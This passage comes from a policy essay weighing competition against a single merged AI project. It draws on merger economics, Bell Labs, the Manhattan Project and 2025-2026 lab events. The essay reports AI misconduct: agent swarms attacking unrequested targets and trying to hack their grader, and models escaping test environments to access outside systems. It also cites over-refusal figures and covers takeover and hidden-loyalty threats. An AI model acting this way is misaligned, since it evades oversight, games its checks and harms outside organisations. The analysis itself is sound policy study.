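Part of this gap exists because the public project first sequenced the genes with known medical value. To account for this, Williams followed the same genes before and after Celera lost control of them. Williams also compared genes that the public project resequenced in 2002 with those it resequenced in 2003, since the order seems to have been unrelated to how promising the genes were. Williams concludes that Celera's control reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%. An extra year of control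 seems to have set knowledge about a gene back by about a year, and the gap was still there years later.

That is a large effect on a small part of the genome. If research were spread evenly over all genes, losing 30% of it on 6% of them would reduce the total by less than 2%. Getting the whole genome even a few months earlier could easily outweigh that loss, so Williams doesn't try to judge whether Celera's entry was good overall.

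How an owner exercises control also matters. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) found that ordinary gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research. The lesson for a single AI project is therefore fairly narrow. A company that held all the frontier models and charged outsiders on restrictive terms could slow outside research, possibly including safety research. A public project, or a private one required to give researchers access, might avoid this.

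### When research-heavy industries consolidate

About a dozen companies made hard disk drives in the mid-1990s, and twenty years later only three did. In *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, Igami and Uetake (2020) built a model in which such companies choose whether to invest in research, merge or leave the market. They fitted it to the industry's history and simulated different merger rules. They found that innovation rises sharply with the first few competitors, then levels off as more are added.

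Igami (2019) explains that blocking mergers can discourage companies from entering an industry and doing research, because it removes the chance of selling to a rival later. A struggling company that can't merge may also close. Igami uses a model to weigh these effects against the higher prices that customers pay after a merger.

Igami, in a seminar summary of *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, says that regulators' usual rule of thumb, which blocks mergers when three or fewer firms exist, is about right. A regulator who followed this rule and counted only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as frontier developers would block any merger between them. But the threshold changed between drafts. Igami and Uetake (2015) concluded that a stricter policy could reduce welfare, while Igami and Uetake (2016) would have blocked mergers at five or fewer firms. Since the same economists got different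 thresholds for the same industry, we shouldn't apply any one of them to AI with much confidence.

Studies of drug companies also suggest that mergers can reduce innovation. *How Mergers Affect Innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) found that research and patenting fell substantially after European drug mergers, both at the merged companies and at their rivals. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) found that buyers were about 23% less likely to continue developing an acquired drug if it overlapped with their own products. Some of these closures may have saved money on duplicated work, but the pattern was stronger where the buyer faced little competition, which suggests that many buyers were protecting existing sales.

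None of these studies covers an invention that could harm everyone, so slower innovation is only a disadvantage in them. If a technology is dangerous, slower innovation could also be an advantage, as with Arrow's monopolist.

### The patents that Bell had to share

For much of the twentieth century the Bell System ran most of the American telephone network, made its own equipment and owned Bell Laboratories, where researchers invented the transistor. In 1956 it settled an antitrust lawsuit by agreeing to license all its existing patents without royalties, including those unrelated to telephones.

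Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, matched Bell's patents with similar patents from other owners and compared how much subsequent inventions built on each group. In the 2017 working-paper version, they estimated that the settlement increased this follow-on invention by 17%, with most of the increase coming from young and small companies. The increase lasted only outside telecommunications.

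The most likely reason is that Bell still controlled the telephone business. A newcomer could use Bell's patents to design a better switchboard, but the main customer was Bell, which bought from its own factories. Newcomers outside telecommunications didn't have this problem, and they had less reason to fear Bell as a competitor because the settlement kept it out of most other industries.

For AI, this suggests that compulsory licensing could spread the benefits of a single project to fields such as medicine or engineering without creating much competition in frontier AI. It would do less good if the licences covered methods that make dangerous models easier to build, which was hardly a concern when licences covered switchboards.

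Bell is also one of the better examples of what a large, protected research organisation can achieve. Its scientists had money, time and colleagues from many fields, and they produced some of the most important inventions of the twentieth century. Watzinger and colleagues studied what happened to inventions once they existed, so their results don't show whether several smaller companies would have invented the transistor sooner or later than Bell did.

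### One bomb project, several methods

In the Manhattan Project, the American government's effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, one authority deliberately paid for rival methods. In May 1942 its scientific leaders had five ways to make the explosive material. Three enriched uranium, by gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation or centrifuges, and two made plutonium in different types of reactor. James Conant, one of those leaders, thought backing all five might cost $500 million. But nobody knew which would work, and he feared that even a three-month delay might be fatal if Germany was also building a bomb. This account comes from *The New World*, the official history (Hewlett and Anderson, 1962).

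The Manhattan Project dropped the centrifuge in November 1942 but built huge plants for two other methods of enriching uranium, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation. *Atomic Audit* (Schwartz, 1998) puts their costs at $512 million and $478 million respectively, together just over half of the $1.9 billion that the whole project had spent by the end of 1945.

In the Manhattan Project, neither uranium enrichment plant was enough by itself. By 1945 the managers were running the methods in sequence, with one plant enriching the uranium slightly and passing it to the next. Lenfle (2011), in *The Strategy of Parallel Approaches in Projects with Unforeseeable Uncertainty*, argues that the project's real strength was its managers' flexibility in adding, dropping and combining methods as they learned. Separate companies competing for a prize would have found it much harder to link their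 plants in sequence.

The project also kept working on an unpopular idea. From 1943 a small group at the Los Alamos laboratory worked on implosion, squeezing the bomb's core with explosives, while most of the effort went into a simpler design that fired one piece of material into another. In the summer of 1944 the scientists realised that the simpler design wouldn't work with plutonium from their reactors, and the laboratory reorganised around implosion (Hoddeson et al., *Critical Assembly*, 1993). Without that small group, the project would have started on implosion more than a year later.

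But the project largely ignored thermal diffusion, a third enrichment method, until 1944, and then needed it in a hurry for the first plant in the final sequence. The method was available because the physicist Philip Abelson had been developing it for the Navy, a separate organisation that President Roosevelt had kept out of the bomb project. The project also dropped the centrifuge, which later became the standard way to enrich uranium, although dropping it may well have been the right decision with the engineering of 1942.

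A single project can therefore keep diverse approaches, at least when it has almost unlimited money and its managers fear delay more than waste and can easily tell whether a method works. A single AI project might have the money and the urgency. But telling whether a safety method works is much harder than measuring the purity of uranium, so the project's managers could drop a good approach without ever finding out that it was good.

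### After the German threat faded

The Manhattan Project's original purpose was to get the bomb before Germany. Walker (1989), in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power*, shows that the German army decided in early 1942 that nuclear weapons wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the research. General Leslie Groves took charge of the American project months later, so for most of its duration it was racing against a rival that had no serious bomb programme.

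The Americans didn't know this. British intelligence officers had largely concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large-scale effort, but the Americans wanted stronger proof. They got it in November 1944, when a scientific intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg. In terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the Americans took more than two and a half years to learn that their rival had stopped.

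The Manhattan Project didn't slow down when evidence arrived that Germany was not close to building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left at the end of 1944 for that reason, and is the only scientist known to have done so. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that its staff had never worked harder than between Germany's surrender and the use of the bomb.

This is suggestive, but the United States was still at war with Japan, so the project's leaders had a military reason to finish quickly. The committee overseeing the project had discussed the Japanese fleet as a possible first target in May 1943. Some leaders had other reasons too. Rotblat recalled Groves saying in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. In *Racing to the Finish*, Goldberg (1995) argues that Groves also wanted to use the bomb before the war ended, partly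 because Congress would otherwise ask what the money had been for.

The case shows that a large project can acquire new reasons to hurry, and that the people running it may have careers and budgets that depend on finishing. It doesn't prove that a single project always ignores the loss of its rival. Groves was impatient, and in the calculations based on Gan's model, a merged AI project was much safer than three racing labs only if its owner was patient.

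### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Some people have called for a Manhattan Project for AI, and critics have attacked the comparison from several directions. Belfield (2022), in *Are You Really in a Race?*, uses the history as a warning. The scientists who urged the United States to build the bomb sincerely believed that they were behind Germany, and they were wrong. People who think that their country must merge its AI developers to beat a rival should therefore check how fast the rival is really going. (This warning has less force for AI now than it did in 2022, because outsiders can test Chinese models and see that they are only months behind.)

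Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) object in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be hard to hide. It would need enormous data centres that rivals could easily spot, and they might try to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The Manhattan Project could hide in remote places from Germany and Japan, although Soviet spies worked inside Los Alamos.

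The Manhattan Project had no private bomb-makers to merge, so it provides no evidence of what is lost when successful competitors combine. It had one customer and a clear finishing point, whereas AI companies serve more than a billion people and improve their products continually. It is also a single case, and people remember it partly because it worked. A fair test of single projects would include expensive ones that failed.

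### Spending, timing and safety

Most of this evidence is about spending and timing. The studies of mergers and of Bell measure how much research and invention took place, and the two plants that made the same material show what parallel methods can cost. The genome race and the response to Germany's exit are about timing. Hill and Stein's research covers both, since it measures hurried work and the cost of repeating it. It is also the closest to evidence about safety, because developers in most models of AI races likewise skip checks to finish first. But a poor protein structure mainly harms the scientists who rely on it and doesn't put the rest of the world at risk.

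Of these projects, only the Manhattan Project arguably risked killing everyone. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that it wouldn't, and the project continued. They were right, but the detailed report on the question, by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, is dated August 1946, more than a year after the first test.

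This seems to favour a single project, because its scientists could discuss the danger openly with each other and had no commercial rival to worry about. However, a small group made the decision in secret, and the people who would have borne the risk knew nothing about it.

The project also hurried its first test. Groves wanted a result in time for President Truman's meeting with Stalin at Potsdam, which opened on July 17, 1945, and the test took place the day before. Germany had surrendered more than two months earlier, and no other country was close to having a bomb. Fallout from the test landed on ranches and small towns in New Mexico. The army had prepared to evacuate nearby residents if the fallout was bad enough, but it didn't warn them beforehand.

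## How competing AI companies behave

Frontier AI companies have close rivals, unlike the Manhattan Project in 1945, so we can check whether they behave like the developers in models of AI races. In 2025 and 2026 they hurried, and some of them had policies that allowed weaker safeguards if rivals had weaker ones. They also repeated each other's work and copied some of each other's safety practices. Their leaders called for a slowdown, but the companies did not slow down much.

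### A few months apart

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Leads can be much shorter. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, beat the previous record on Epoch AI's capabilities index by 5 points, or about four months of progress at the recent rate. By November 17, Epoch AI had found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it.

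In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes more risk when its lead is small. A company that is only a week ahead could lose first place by testing for an extra month. Leads among the frontier companies are small, so they are in roughly the position where the model predicts the most corner-cutting.

### Shorter tests and conditional promises

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine its o3 model (Criddle, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*). Two years earlier, testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one of them said testing revealed some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That's plausible, and a shorter testing period can include just as many tests, but automation doesn't help much with dangers nobody has thought to test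 for.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Neither report shows that rivalry was the cause, since a company with no rivals might also have impatient investors. The companies' safety frameworks are better evidence because they mention rivals explicitly. (A safety framework is a company's written policy on which safeguards it needs before it trains or releases a more dangerous model.)

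OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar clause in 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they achieve much less if only one company adopts them.

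In its clause, Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already created a serious risk, Anthropic's own weaker safeguards would add only a little more. As in Polborn's model, this holds only if the companies' risks are closely linked. If their AI systems could fail independently, a second unsafe system would add almost as much risk as the first.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise not to train more capable AI models unless it had adequate safeguards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it didn't make sense for the company to bind itself while competitors carried on. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is close to what the models predict, since companies in them can be careful when they are ahead or when a rule binds everyone.

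These clauses don't necessarily make the race worse, because a company has less to gain from cutting safeguards first if it knows its rivals will match the cut. But this deterrent works only if rivals can see the cut, and a company can shorten its internal tests without anyone outside noticing.

### From Davos to September

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Hassabis said he thought he would. Amodei also said he would prefer a slower pace, but he thought an agreement with foreign rivals would be very hard to enforce. He added that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work that out.

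In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down without waiting for China, giving two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

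Amodei also said a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack. Researchers couldn't have learned much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. As in Gan's model, the case for delay depends on how much researchers learn in each extra month.

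The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

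*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects the replies. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also agreed, but later explained that pacing meant going more slowly than would otherwise be possible, not stopping. That promise is hard to check because nobody outside OpenAI knows how fast it could have gone.

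President Trump called the warnings a conspiracy that pleased only China. His adviser David Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down, saying they were setting the pace and didn't need anyone's permission.

Sacks has a point, because nothing stops a worried company from slowing down by itself. But a company that does so suffers all the disadvantages of its delay, while its rivals and the public get most of the benefit. If the only result is that it falls behind, it also loses some influence over what happens next. The models therefore predict roughly what happened in September, when companies readily said everyone should slow down but were much less willing to go first.

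### The accord of September 29

The main government response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's new name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its terms. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment, and that prevent them from accessing outside systems in unintended ways;
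- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above.

The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

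The accord falls far short of a common rule because it has no limit on speed, no regulator and no penalty. In Gan's model, audits like these reduce the risk only if they lead companies to do more safety research. The accord also does little about secrecy, which in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can be enough to make rivals race. An auditor who finds that a company has secretly built a much stronger model tells that company's board, not its competitors. The regular meetings might help a little if the companies are willing to tell each other what they are building.

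### Six weeks, or two to three days

In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), a wire story, reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as in the previous year. This doesn't prove that Anthropic ignored its own advice, because it might have gone even faster without that advice, and the comparison with the previous year includes months before the September essay.

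On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and usually longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's other research continues.

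Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period, during which it won't use a significantly stronger new model to help develop later ones. Amodei proposes that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland's median estimates suggest that waiting periods delay progress much more than one late training run does, provided that companies keep to them throughout the takeoff:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
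|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland's uncertainty ranges are wide, and the second row generously assumes that the rule applies to every small improvement in a model. Even so, the delays are far shorter than the years Lifland thinks safety requires.

Anthropic's actions fit models in which a company near the front has room for a little caution, but not a model in which every company goes as fast as it can. Anthropic gave something up by delaying six weeks, and it acted before any rival had promised to match it. It's too early to know whether competitors will slow down too or use the time to get ahead.

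### One theorem, found twice

In October 2026 two companies separately solved the same famous problem, an unusually clear example of duplication. In a 3-SAT problem, each condition involves up to three yes-or-no variables, and the task is to find out whether any setting of the variables meets every condition. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible settings. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that even the best method's running time grows exponentially with n, and many other results in computer science relied on it.

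On October 26, OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI. Anthropic published its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input on October 16, too early to have copied OpenAI's published result.

The companies duplicated each other's search for an algorithm and the work of turning it into a complete proof. If OpenAI had never tried, the public would probably still have had a refutation soon afterwards, so OpenAI's work mostly saved time. OpenAI gained the credit for publishing first, but much of that credit would otherwise have gone to a competitor, which economists call business stealing.

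The second proof probably added very little confirmation, because OpenAI's proof came in a form that a computer could check line by line, as Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For illustration, suppose that an independent attempt agrees with a correct result 90% of the time and with an incorrect one 20% of the time. Agreement would then raise our confidence in a result from 99.9% to about 99.98%, or from 70% to 91%. Most findings about AI safety are more like the second case, because they depend on experiments with particular models and a computer can't check them line by line. Repeating them in another company with different models is therefore much more useful than repeating a proof.

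The second discovery also showed that the result didn't depend on one company's methods, and it would have been a backup if OpenAI had failed or kept its result secret. But a single project could have had a backup by giving the problem to two teams. Fortnow also reports that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. They built on the published result, which is usually a better use of effort than finding it again.

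The search probably cost little compared with developing the two models that made it possible. Most of the money at stake in a merger is spent on that development, and the example doesn't show how much of it is wasted, because both companies also use their models to serve customers. Companies may also duplicate work on famous open problems more than they duplicate other work, since they all know about these problems and want the publicity of solving them.

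### Similar methods, quickly copied

AI companies use similar enough methods that they can easily adopt each other's findings. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives several examples. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but the release proved that the approach could succeed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

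Some of the copying is less open. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of another company's model. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies distilled its models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Hashim and colleagues report that in September 2026, security researchers used Claude to break into OpenAI's systems and gained access to many of its algorithmic secrets.

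Fast copying reduces waste because a follower doesn't need to explore every path the leader explored. But rivals can't learn from a release which approaches failed, so companies can still repeat each other's dead ends. This repetition caused most of the losses in Akcigit and Liu's model.

Several competing companies don't necessarily provide several approaches. All the leading companies train very large models on huge amounts of data and then refine them. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in September that growing models this way, instead of engineering them, would end in losing everything. If Selsam is right, having three companies doesn't help much, because none of them engineers its models instead. A single project might not do so either, but it could pay a team to try.

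Their failures look similar too. By the time of the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. So the companies' risks seem at least partly linked, as Polborn assumes. But the companies keep the details of their training secret, so outsiders can't tell whether these failures had the same cause.

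### Rivalry over safety

So far rivalry has mostly looked bad for safety, but companies also compete for staff, customers and public trust. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the beneficial form of this competition a "race to the top". He writes that many Anthropic recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

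Here a chief executive is describing his own company's strategy, and he doesn't name the practices. Some public events fit his account. Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The same seems to have happened with embedded evaluators. Anthropic promised them in September 2026 and gave six METR staff access in October. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR.

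Government pressure may explain part of both sequences. Britain asked companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and the White House accord calls for external auditors. The copies can also be weaker than the original. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can require only narrow redactions in its evaluators' reports. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) explains that OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope and that the company can ask them to delay publication.

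Another benefit of having several developers is that they can test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their public models in 2025. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Each company had an interest in finding faults that the other might have overlooked or played down. A single project could set up an internal team to do this, but the team's managers would answer to the same people as the developers whose work it criticised.

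Amodei admits that although a company can influence its rivals' safety practices more strongly when it is in the lead, being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If the industry's best safety practices are still far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes, this is a bad trade-off, particularly since Amodei says that a company can also influence its rivals from second place.

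Competition for reputation also encourages some safety practices more than others. Recruits and customers can see whether a company publishes its test results or lets in outside evaluators, but they can't easily see whether it spent an extra month looking for hidden problems. A close race discourages that sort of care most.

### Is there a finish line?

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI companies and countries are not in a race. The space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but AI has no such endpoint. Users switch easily between models, and few AI products become more valuable as more people use them, so an early lead doesn't lock in customers. Knowledge also leaks quickly, so a leader that speeds up may speed up its rivals too. A country could win permanently only by using its lead to disable or subjugate the others, and Arbel and Tokson think anyone who has this in mind should say so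 openly.

This argument is mainly about the United States and China, but it matters just as much for competing companies. If being first is worth little, companies lose most of their reason to rush recklessly, and much of the case for a merger disappears. In Choi and colleagues' example, rivals wait for safety tests when the first mover keeps 55% of the market and release early when it keeps 75%. AI could still be dangerous even if being first were worth little, because each company would continue to ignore some of the risk it created for everyone else.

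The main exception is AI that improves itself. Suppose two companies follow the same path three months apart. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable. That lead might be enough for the leader to do something irreversible before the rival catches up. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would be so explosive, because technologies usually run into diminishing returns and AI also needs chips and electricity. But they wrote in May 2026, and Amodei describes a drastic acceleration since about that summer.

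The beliefs of companies and governments also affect whether they race. Arbel and Tokson point out that talk of a race can create one, because each side sees the other's spending as a threat and responds. If Trump is convinced that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as he wrote in September, the United States may race even if he is wrong.

### No developer without rivals

All of this evidence comes from companies with competitors, because every frontier developer has rivals. It shows that these companies hurry, but not how much less a single project would hurry. A merger might lengthen OpenAI's tests again if the company shortened them because of Google and Anthropic, but it might change nothing if OpenAI did so because its tests had improved or its investors were impatient.

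Google before ChatGPT is perhaps the closest comparison. It announced a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021 but didn't release it widely, partly because it worried about false or offensive answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by March 2023 Google had opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public. Rivalry seems to have pushed a cautious leader to move faster. But Google earned most of its money from search, which a chatbot might have damaged, so it could equally have been Arrow's monopolist, with little reason to replace its own product. Either way, the public got the technology later, and the delay would have improved safety only if Google had used the time to work on it.

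Without a real comparison, people have to rely on judgement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. On average, the experts put the chance that competitive dynamics cause a catastrophe by late 2030 at 16.6% if companies and governments carry on as they are. The study's threshold for catastrophe is fairly low, at more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparably serious harm to society. With pragmatic safeguards, the estimated chance fell to 10% or less for competitive dynamics but stayed above 10% for the centralisation of power. The experts seem to think that competition can become much safer without a merger, and that concentrated power would be harder to make safe.

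## Arguments over a single national or international AI project

The idea of a single AI project has some official support. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, as Katzke and Futerman note in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). Others want several countries to share one project.

### The case for centralising

The simplest argument for a single project is that merging the American developers would end the race between them. In most of the models above, this removes a reason to take less care over safety.

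A merged project might also get further ahead of China and use some of its lead to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States do extra alignment work (making sure AI does what its developers intend) just as AI started to improve itself quickly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a lead helps only if the government chooses to use it this way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

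A single project would also mean only one organisation to protect from thieves and only one for inspectors to watch. Theft matters because anyone who steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, can run it without paying to train it.

### Hadshar and Davidson's doubts about one Western project

In a Forethought note on a single Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh these benefits against the dangers of concentrated power. They think it's very unclear whether centralising would be good, but tentatively guess that it would be bad.

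They expect a merger to reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project could still compete with each other. Without a merger, the separate companies might also be decently regulated, and would then race less than they do now.

Their main worry is power. The project would have more money and computing power than any company it replaced, and several restraints would disappear:

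- No other Western developer would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing.
- The project wouldn't need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so everyone else might have to make do with much weaker AI.
- It would probably work more closely with the government. There is only one president, who can't be equally close to several companies.

In the worst case, a small group could use the project to take permanent control of the country. Hadshar and Davidson are particularly concerned about secret loyalties, where somebody trains an AI model to serve a few people's interests while it appears to serve everyone. Experts at a rival company would be more likely to notice this than people without comparable technology.

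Good rules might help. For example, many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid the project from lobbying or investing in the media. But a monopoly would sell good products only while the rules lasted, whereas a company with competitors has to do so to survive. Hadshar and Davidson hadn't seen a plan that would stop a project from ignoring its rules once it was powerful enough.

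They find the effect on information security unclear. One project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but spies would also attack it harder and perhaps sooner, before its defences were ready. A very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had.

A simple calculation is more favourable to the single project. If each of three companies has an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 27%. A single project could therefore be more than twice as likely as any one company to lose its weights, and the overall chance of dangerous models being stolen would still be lower. The calculation is less reassuring about China, which Hadshar and Davidson expect to be one of the most capable and determined attackers.

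### Replies to the note

Some published replies say the note underestimates the case for merging. Even if nobody is racing, each additional project is another chance to build a dangerous AI, and one might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The same problem arises in the variation on Polborn's model where developers' systems fail independently. Another reply says the power of the people who control AI matters only if people do control it, so the note's conclusion depends on the assumption that an AI takeover is unlikely.

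Hadshar and Davidson do think so. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and they accept that a higher figure could change their conclusion. For example, a merger that cuts the chance of an AI takeover by 4 percentage points but raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 8 is a bad idea if the dictatorship would be more than half as bad as the takeover. If the merger cut the chance of a takeover by 20 points instead, it would be worthwhile even if the two outcomes were equally bad. So two people who are equally worried about dictatorship can disagree about a merger because they disagree about how likely misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe.

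A government might appoint someone to run the merged project who didn't take the dangers seriously, and no other Western developer could then offer a safer alternative. This is a stronger objection to merging than the general complaint about bureaucracy, because slowness might be useful here.

### How a rival country could respond

A foreign rival can reverse the case for a merger. Besides bureaucracy, Chinese interference could slow an American project. For example, China might blockade Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

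In the earlier calculation from Gan's model, pooling three labs' chips cut the takeoff period from 18 months to 12.5. If a Chinese project would take 24 months, the merger increases the American lead from 6 months to 11.5. The American project could then pause for 5.5 months at the most dangerous point and still keep its original lead. But if China merges its own developers and also finishes 5.5 months sooner, the lead returns to 6 months and both countries have less time to make AI safe.

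Hadshar and Davidson guess that if American AI projects merged, China would speed up its own AI development and try harder to steal American models. They could be wrong if China doesn't have enough chips to compete, in which case a merger would be more likely to buy time for safety.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything). They don't see the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and most talk of a race comes from the United States. The American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China. A large American project might therefore start the race its supporters wanted to win. However, the evidence is mostly about China's public behaviour, and Chinese companies are close enough behind to join a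 race quickly if their government decided to.

### RAND's model of two countries

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when two countries would choose careful over accelerated development. Each country chooses without knowing the other's choice. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If they choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's probability of being first is x, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c, the expected harm from a catastrophe.

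If its rival is careful, a country that accelerates raises its chance of coming first from one half to 1 − x. It therefore accelerates if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

For example, if A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the left side is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table shows a country's expected payoff for two values of c.

| Expected harm (c) | Both careful | It accelerates alone | Only its rival accelerates | Both accelerate |
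|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 46 | 14 | 30 |

When the harm is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the harm is 30, each prefers to be careful if the other is. But if one accelerates, the other does too, because it is already exposed to the danger and holding back would only give up its chance of coming first.

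Abraham and colleagues' formula suggests how a merger could backfire, though they don't model one. If each country came to believe that losing to a state-run project would leave it with nothing, B would fall from 20 to 0 and the gain from accelerating would rise from 16 to 20. An expected harm of 18 would then no longer deter them. If sharing the benefits instead let the loser expect 60, the gain from accelerating would fall to 8.

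The results also depend on the assumption that two accelerating countries are no more dangerous than one. If the second added another 30 to the expected harm, a country would do better to stay careful even if its rival accelerated, because it would get 14 by staying careful and 0 by accelerating.

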